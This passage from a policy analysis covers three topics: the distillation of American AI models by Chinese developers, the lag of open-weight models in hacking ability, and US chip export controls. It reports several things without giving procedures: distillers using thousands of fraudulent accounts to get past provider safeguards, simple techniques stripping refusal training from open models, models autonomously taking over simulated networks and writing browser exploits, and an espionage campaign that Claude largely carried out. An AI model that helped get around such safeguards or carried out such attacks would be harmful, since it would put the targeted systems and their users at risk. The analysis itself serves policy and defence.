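AIME has only 30 problems, so small differences in score mean little. The s1 model solved 17 of them, up from 8 before training. The researchers gained two of the 17 at inference by inserting the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop reasoning, which often made it recheck its work.

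The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on all 59,000 examples gave little further improvement, while training on 1,000 picked at random gave much worse results than training on the selected set. Only about 54% of the teacher's solutions in the final set were correct, so the student was apparently learning how to work through a problem rather than memorising answers.

These prices exclude the cost of pre-training, which Alibaba had already paid. All four students began as its Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion weights. Before distillation, the one used for s1 could solve 84% of an easier set of competition problems. A thousand examples are too few to teach much mathematics, so the training probably drew out abilities the model already had.

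Knowledge seems to transfer less well than reasoning. The s1 model gained 30 points on AIME but only 11 on the science questions, which depend more on facts. The distilled R1 model also came closer to R1 in mathematics than in science. A small student model can store fewer facts, and even 800,000 answers cover only part of what a large model has learned.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and developers have moved on to copying skills for longer tasks. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then trained a smaller model on those plans to organise such work.

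The models that developers allegedly build this way have also become much larger. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot says K3 trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but beats the other models it tested. The US government alleges that Moonshot distilled Fable to build K3.

### Documented and alleged copying

Some of the people who distilled American models have described it publicly. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) covers a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one case from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual training examples for an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. An earlier Reuters review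 of over 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had also trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

The claims about secret copying on an industrial scale come mainly from the American companies and the US government. OpenAI first accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in January 2025, soon after R1 came out. A year later, OpenAI told US lawmakers about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work, as Computer Weekly reported.

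The most detailed published account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it identified the developers through internet addresses, payment patterns and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says it caught MiniMax while the copying was under way, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

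In June 2026 Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of running a larger campaign that used almost 25,000 accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks (Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

Anthropic's account is specific, but outsiders cannot check it against the records, and the company competes with those it accuses. The counts are also a poor measure of how much each developer gained. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the February total, but its 150,000 exchanges were 150 times the number of examples used to train s1. DeepSeek also used some of its queries to have Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, which may have helped more than copying the same number of answers.

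The US government has made broader claims with less public evidence. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, made the accusation about Kimi K3 without explaining how the government knew, as CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026) noted. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation. The agencies called it the "critical core" of the companies' development work and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

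The agencies say in their advisory that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's release in August 2025, seven months after R1's. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, but the alleged distillation period still ended before GPT-5 was released. The agencies also call V3's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure does exclude data costs, but nobody has shown how much distilled data V3 used.

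China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Critics in the United States say that American companies built their models largely on other people's text, mostly without permission or payment.

Claims about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI progress are the hardest to test. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap between US and Chinese AI has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

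The best evidence so far comes from Z.ai, which planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed the date. An anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. This suggests that Z.ai depended to some extent on the outputs of American models. But the company also released GLM-5.4 that month, and says a new design lets that model match others about three times its size. Better engineering may make up for some of the lost access.

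### Proposed laws and talks with China

In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43–0 for the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* by the think tank IAPS. The bill would require the government to assess large-scale copying, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains. The day after the vote, Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo that made similar accusations and promised to share information with AI companies.

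The administration has been more cautious about penalties. A government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had still not listed Chinese open-weight developers over distillation. Zhou also describes a Senate proposal to bar the Defense Department from using many Chinese models, including models distilled from them. This would shrink the market for copies but would not prevent developers from making them.

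Any law against model theft has to distinguish it from ordinary research. Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that existing hacking and trade secret laws are probably too weak, but that the House bill could discourage legitimate work. A second bill, introduced in October, would have the US standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance for companies. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) reports that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack.

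The two governments also discussed the problem at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026. US officials warned that some copying could amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against such theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

### Defences and their cost to honest users

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. These terms let a company close an account, but they are hard to enforce against a developer abroad who uses false names. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, yet it found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Companies therefore check customers' identities and look for unusual patterns across many accounts. As a result, students, independent researchers and small firms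 also have to prove who they are, and automated checks sometimes flag the wrong people.

Hiding a model's reasoning deprives distillers of the most useful training material. Anthropic encrypts its models' reasoning and now restricts changes to earlier parts of a conversation, as its *Preserved thinking* describes. Honest developers who make such changes to shorten long conversations or update a tool have to rewrite their software or pay for extra output. Hidden reasoning also makes it harder for customers to check how a model reached its answer.

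According to Zhou, Anthropic said its measures had cut the reasoning that others could extract by 90% to 99%, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%. If that rate applied to accounts, a service with a million honest customers could still wrongly flag up to a thousand of them.

Companies can also give suspected copiers worse answers. The three US agencies recommend subtle changes to responses, but secret changes can also spoil an honest researcher's experiment. According to the news aggregator goargulaainews.web.app (2026), Anthropic apologised in June 2026 for making such secret changes with Fable 5 and said it would instead openly switch suspicious queries to an older model.

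### What distillation means for an agreement

A limit on training compute would miss most of what a student model gains from distillation. Training s1 used at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, assuming the chips ran at their full theoretical speed, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of what V3 took. A treaty could also count the compute used to train the teacher and the starting model, but inspectors would have to trace where a developer's training data came from. That would be hard because the teacher's saved answers are ordinary text, which developers can edit or mix with other material.

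A leading developer that sells access to its model spreads capability even if it never publishes the weights. An agreement that covered only training would not prevent this. But limiting leading developers would also limit what others can copy, because distillation mainly brings a student model closer to its teacher. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs made elsewhere.

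Account checks cannot stop developers from distilling a model whose weights are public, because anyone can run it without an account. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B, for example, were distilled from Chinese open-weight models. Once a follower has copied an ability and published the resulting model, developers in any country can distil it again. Defences at American companies can therefore delay the spread of an ability, but probably only until a good open-weight teacher appears.

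Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, since copying at scale requires advanced chips. The argument is more convincing for a model like Kimi K3 than for s1, which needed 16 chips for less than half an hour.

An agreement on distillation itself would restrict China more than the United States, because Chinese developers do most of the alleged copying. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the October bill, believes China is deliberately staying 6 to 12 months behind, at 5% to 10% of the American cost. If he is right, Beijing would want something substantial in return for giving up that strategy. If China's capability lag grows in 2027, that would suggest the new defences work, though tighter US chip rules took effect in the same months as the defences and could also widen the lag.

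## Open-weight models and the lag in cyber capability

The open-weight models that did best in government hacking tests in 2026 all came from Chinese companies, and anyone can download them. Hacking is one of the few dangerous abilities for which government testers have measured the capability lag more than once, so these measurements are some of the best evidence on how long an ability stays exclusive to the leading companies.

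### Why nobody can undo an open release

A company that keeps its model's weights private can monitor for misuse, filter requests, close accounts, repair failed safeguards or withdraw the model, because every request passes through computers the company controls. Once it publishes the weights, other people hold complete copies on computers it cannot monitor, and it cannot recall those copies.

Safeguards built into a model remain after its weights are published, but they are weak. The usual safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Someone with the weights can undo it with a little more training on examples of compliance, and often even this retraining is unnecessary. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of the model that Z.ai released in August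 2026 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards switched on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but independent testers have also met little resistance from open models.

A hosting company that rents access to an open model could still monitor its customers. But when researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on the Firefox browser, no provider refused or intervened, including the model's developer, Z.ai (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). A customer turned away by one host could also go to another or run the model privately.

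Privacy is also one of the main attractions of open models for honest users. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023, lists several other benefits alongside it in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Users can run an open model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own work and pay only for the computing. No supplier can alter or withdraw a model that users have come to depend on. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

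### The July 2026 tests

AISI tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and measured their lag from the release dates of the closed models that had performed equally well.

One set of tests consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, breaking into a website or defeating weak encryption. Of these, 18 need only a general technical background, 25 suit someone with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 need three to ten years and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

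AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with deliberate weaknesses. In a range called The Last Ones, a model starts inside a company network of about 20 machines and must complete a chain of 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Over ten runs, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older.

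Together these results indicate a lag of 4 to 7 months. In unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. AISI gives the ranges less weight than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges. When a model stalls on a range, it is also hard to tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

The open models were also much cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro $0.28. An attacker could make about 70 attempts on the network with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if V4-Pro has some chance of success, and it made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was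 seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

The most important limit of these tests is that the network had no security staff or defensive software, and setting off alarms did not count against a model. Real intruders often fail because someone notices them. AISI's results are therefore better evidence of how models compare with each other than of how many real companies they could break into. The lag may also be slightly shorter than AISI reports, because its testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

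The US government's testing centre, CAISI, independently reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber ability on a par with that of Opus 4.6, again a lag of four months.

### Whether open models could match the jump of spring 2026

AISI warned that its July result might not last. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, and that no earlier model had completed it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of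 3 to 13 months. Followers might have needed much longer to repeat a jump of that size.

The first evidence came in July from Moonshot's Kimi K3, which UK AISI and CAISI tested jointly (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, little more than three months after Mythos Preview had first done so. By other measures it was well behind the best American models. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for those models and 11 for GLM-5.2. On a benchmark of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average.

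Moonshot then gave K3 much more post-training and released the result in October as Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) compares it with Claude Mythos 5, which AISI treats as the closed frontier of June 2026. AISI built three new ranges for this comparison, with stronger security than The Last Ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed results.

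The first range, Doing Life, is a small company network that follows basic official security advice, with antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. K3.1 Pro finished in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. In a harder version, the model starts outside the network, with no passwords and only one vulnerable website to attack. K3.1 Pro finished in 1 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 got no further than step 21. On average, though, the two did about equally well. Each successful run with K3.1 Pro cost around $42.

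The third range, Zero Energy, is AISI's hardest. It has no planted weaknesses, and the security specialists who reviewed it knew of no way in. Both models failed all 12 attempts. A few days before AISI published the results for K3.1 Pro, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the range.

With only 10 to 12 attempts per range, AISI cannot rule out modest differences between K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5. It also did not test how well K3.1 Pro writes exploits (programs that take advantage of a particular flaw). That omission matters because Moonshot says it deliberately reduced this ability before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Nobody outside the company has shown how much ability the model lost, or how easily someone with the weights could restore it by further training.

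Epoch AI's October estimate of a 6 to 7 month lag comes from its index of hacking benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3, then the top open model, matched the score the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported more favorable figures from Z.ai, the model's developer, in which GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models on the CyberGym benchmark. But Epoch AI had already suspected in June that the best models were close to the highest possible score on CyberGym, so a lead there means little.

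| Tester and date | Open-weight model | Test | Level it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
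| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber benchmarks | Closed frontier at the time | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | New simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4.5 months |

These figures agree better than they seem to, because the lag depends heavily on which closed model serves as the reference. Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced two months earlier. Counted from Mythos Preview, K3.1 Pro was about six and a half months behind, close to Epoch AI's estimate. An attacker who wants privacy also has to wait for K3.1 Pro's weights, which came out later than the model itself. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised them by 4 November, eleven days after the launch.

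It isn't clear whether open models lag more in cyber capability than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026, which is shorter than its estimate for cyber. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which was six months behind in general ability and four in cyber. A two-month difference is probably within the methods' margin of error. All the recent evidence still points to a lag of roughly half a year, and the jump in spring 2026 did not lengthen it much.

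### How the danger grows while the lag stays the same

A constant lag means that open models improve as fast as closed ones. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete by itself, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling at least every eight months. If the best closed model can complete tasks of length *T*, an open model that trails it by six months can complete tasks of length

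*T* × 2^(−6/8) ≈ 0.59 × *T*

Suppose an open-weight model trails a closed one by six months, and the length of the tasks each can complete doubles every eight months. When the closed model can complete eight-hour tasks, the open one can complete tasks of about 4.8 hours. Eight months later, the figures are 16 and about 9.5 hours. The lag is still six months, but the gap in task length has doubled from about 3.2 to 6.5 hours. The open model, which anyone can download, can also complete tasks twice as long as before.

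The harm depends on that absolute level, because a better closed model does not make most targets harder to attack. GLM-5.2, the best open model in June, stalled about a third of the way through a network with no defensive software. By December, an open model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts to take over a network with antivirus on every machine. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 97% of the time, provided failed attempts did not alert anyone. A small firm that follows basic security advice was probably safe from open models in June and is less safe now, although the lag hardly changed.

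AISI expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's closed frontier models during 2027. If so, networks as well secured as Zero Energy have perhaps six months to a year before attackers can use such a model privately.

### What defenders can do with a few months

Anthropic treated the lag as a head start for defenders. In April 2026 it withheld Mythos Preview from the public and offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in free use. These organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws publicly recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

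It is uncertain how much of this was due to Mythos Preview. Older models would also have found many flaws if given a large bug-hunting budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a clear advance in writing exploits but had a smaller advantage in finding flaws. Writing exploits also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves people from checking false alarms.

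Defenders' head start lasted less than five months if it ended with GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived" and that GLM-5.3 was one of them. Epoch AI's index suggests that this claim was a little early. If the lag is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, 6 to 7 months puts the model at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Either way, defenders had about half a year to find each flaw, write the fix and get users to install it.

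Fixes can also help attackers. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes changes to its code before it sends the updated browser to users, and an attacker can read those changes to learn where the current version is weak. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 only the information public when each of six Firefox versions came out in September and October 2026. For every version, the model built a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took the model at most 48 hours, though the researchers spent over $100,000 in all, including setup and testing.

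Some of these attacks also needed a separate, previously unreported flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in late October. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after another $100,000 of computing. Mozilla and Google now release updates every week, but an attacker who needs two days can still attack before the next update. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) agrees with Microsoft that fixes now have to be installed "immediately".

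A head start helps most where a supplier can find and fix flaws quietly and update everyone's software at once. It helps least with equipment that owners rarely update, such as industrial controls or hospital devices, where a flaw can go unpatched for years after a fix exists.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before publishing the statement. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected, and both companies now plan to finish switching to them in the first half of 2027.

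AISI's July estimate implies that an open-weight model would match a December release between April and July 2027. That is about when two of the world's most capable technology companies expect to finish their own switch, and most organisations will take longer. The models in question were not yet public, which may give defenders some extra months. But two companies made such findings independently, so a third could as well, and other researchers now know from the announcement that there is something to find. Secrecy also cannot protect messages already intercepted and stored.

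### The attacks of autumn 2026

In late October 2026, so many critical flaws in widely used software came to light that people began calling it "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) mentions flaws known as PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code. A few days later, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions of dollars. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to such incidents were overstretched.

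The public evidence does not show whether the attackers used open-weight models. Many of the October reports were disclosures of flaws, which can come from defenders' routine work, and cryptocurrency exchanges suffered large thefts long before AI could write exploits. Attackers could have run GLM-5.3 privately, since its weights had been available for about two months, but not K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot had not yet published.

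Better evidence may be slow to appear. Investigators know about some earlier AI attacks, including an espionage campaign that Claude largely carried out, because Anthropic detected them on its own service and reported them. Someone who runs an open model on private machines leaves no record with a developer. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that this makes open models the greater danger. Criminal groups could use them to manage teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in, and no company would be able to see or stop it.

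A few weeks before Black October, Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. Warnings of disaster were in effect predictions that events could refute. After October, Lambert largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it", and conceded that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive and turbulent change in how companies maintain software. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. To use the Firefox flaw, a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page.

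Two months without a catastrophe is some evidence against the most dire warnings about models at GLM-5.3's level. It is much weaker evidence about K3.1 Pro, which is newer, or about the models that will follow in 2027.

### Resilience or withholding

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against relying on nonproliferation for AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that nonproliferation gets harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, that one leak can defeat it, and that it concentrates AI in a few companies, whose failures then affect everyone. They favour resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from attacks, whoever has the technology.

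"AI as Normal Technology" argues for putting defences close to the point of attack. A model asked to write a marketing email cannot tell whether the sender is a fraudster, but an email filter can check where the message came from and where its links lead. The paper also argues that automated bug-finding is likely to favour defenders, as earlier tools have, because software makers can scan their own code before they release it.

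Open models are useful for this kind of defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Z.ai makes a similar case for GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, the company wants strong tools to be available to small security teams and volunteer programmers, not just to a few closed-model companies.

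The main objection to Delangue's claim is that defenders adapt more slowly than attackers. Papadatos, of the French safety organisation SaferAI, calls the claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. The Firefox experiments support this, since even a well-run project with weekly updates was too slow. Defenders also have to protect every machine, because an attacker needs only one that is out of date.

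In AISI's December tests, K3.1 Pro could not break into the well-secured network, so good security stops the best open model that AISI has tested. But the strongest closed models can already break in, and their abilities will probably spread. Resilience therefore has to keep improving as fast as the frontier, which takes time. Withholding weights can provide some of that time, but only if every developer near the frontier does it. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview did not prevent Z.ai and Moonshot from publishing models with similar abilities within months.

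The case for withholding model weights is strongest in the first months after a large jump in cyber capability, when defenders have the most to fix and few other developers could undermine the delay by releasing a similar model. The case weakens as costs fall and more developers can train such a model. A permanent ban on publishing models with a given level of capability would therefore lose its effect over time, but a delay of six months or a year could be worthwhile even if everyone expects the capability to spread eventually.

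### China's choice over open release

Since the strongest open models are Chinese, any delay would depend mainly on the Chinese government. Open release has won foreign users for Chinese models and is an important part of China's strategy for competing with the United States. Researchers who spoke to Shen (2026) in July said that the government was weighing these benefits against the security risks. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego thought that China might come to share the United States' view that models with abilities like those of Mythos are too dangerous to release, especially with open weights.

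Chinese companies have begun to take precautions. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, and said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. An observer quoted by Baptista and Chen saw this as a sign that Chinese practice was becoming more sophisticated. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's continuing requirement that organisations register before using the most capable hacking models. Two weeks is long enough to test a model but too short to repair much of the world's software, and Z.ai's screening systems don't cover copies that run elsewhere.

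The American government has not settled the question either. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models reportedly does not yet cover open ones. Joint US-Chinese safety guidelines that left out open-weight models would not address the way these abilities now reach everyone else.

A shared rule on open release would be easier to verify than most limits on AI. Training can happen in secret, but releasing weights is public, so each government could see at once whether the other's companies were complying. Inspectors would not need access to data centres or models. The rule would not cover stolen weights or anonymous uploads, and it could not recall GLM-5.3 or K3.1 Pro, which anyone can keep using and improving.

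## US chip export controls as efficiency improves

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls make computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, while algorithmic progress keeps reducing the amount they need to reach a given capability. The controls can therefore delay Chinese developers from reaching that capability but not prevent it, and faster algorithmic progress shortens the delay.

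### How the rules changed

The 2022 rules covered chips that combined high performance with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, dropped the link-speed test, which brought the H800 under control. It also began requiring licences for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Later changes left it unclear whether this requirement still applied, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026).

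In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of closed models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Companies had until 15 May to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

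Policy towards China then changed direction several times. According to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025), the administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. After a summit with Xi Jinping later that year, Trump said Chinese customers could also buy the much more powerful H200. BIS wrote this into its rules in January 2026, then tightened the rules for third countries in November.

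### What US companies may sell in December 2026

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider sales to China case by case if a chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify for case-by-case review. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not, and BIS presumes it will refuse a licence for them.

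An exporter has to certify that the sale will not delay orders from US customers and that total shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of those to US customers. The buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each batch. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips for China pass through the United States, which charges a 25% tariff on them.

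The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter to 25 October, but its interim chief executive said on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to ship more (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

Until November, a Chinese company could legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that selling access to computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes most of this gap. It also requires licences for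 five countries where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China.

| Destination or customer | Rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China: H200-class chips and weaker ones | Licence, decided case by case |
| China: more powerful chips | Licence, with refusal presumed |
| Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad | Licence, with refusal presumed |
| Data centres anywhere that supply more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Licence, decided case by case |
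| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence, except for US-owned companies that meet reporting rules |
| Other countries of concern, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Licence |
| Most other countries | No licence, unless a Chinese company owns the buyer or the data centre rule applies |

The data centre rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule also formally removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

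The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H200s. V3's final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, which do as much arithmetic per hour as H200s. A Chinese company could therefore still train a model of that size without a licence in one foreign data centre in about five months. A year later, training a model of the same ability on the same chips would take under two months if efficiency improved 3-fold, or about two weeks if it improved 10-fold. BIS would have to keep lowering the limit to restrict the same level of ability.

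### How long a control delays an ability

Suppose an ability costs *A* dollars of training compute today, and every developer has a budget of *B* dollars. Efficiency gains cut the cost *r*-fold a year, so after *t* years the ability costs *A*/*r*^*t*. An unrestricted developer can afford it when *A*/*r*^*t* = *B*. If export controls multiply a country's cost of compute by *k*, its developers have to wait until *kA*/*r*^*t* = *B*. Solving each equation for *t* and subtracting gives

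delay = ln *k* / ln *r*

The cost and the budget cancel out, so the delay is the same for cheap and expensive abilities, as long as neither developer can afford them yet.

| Increase in the cost of compute (*k*) | Delay at 3-fold a year | Delay at 10-fold a year | Delay at 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 5-fold | 18 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10-fold | 25 months | 12 months | 7 months |

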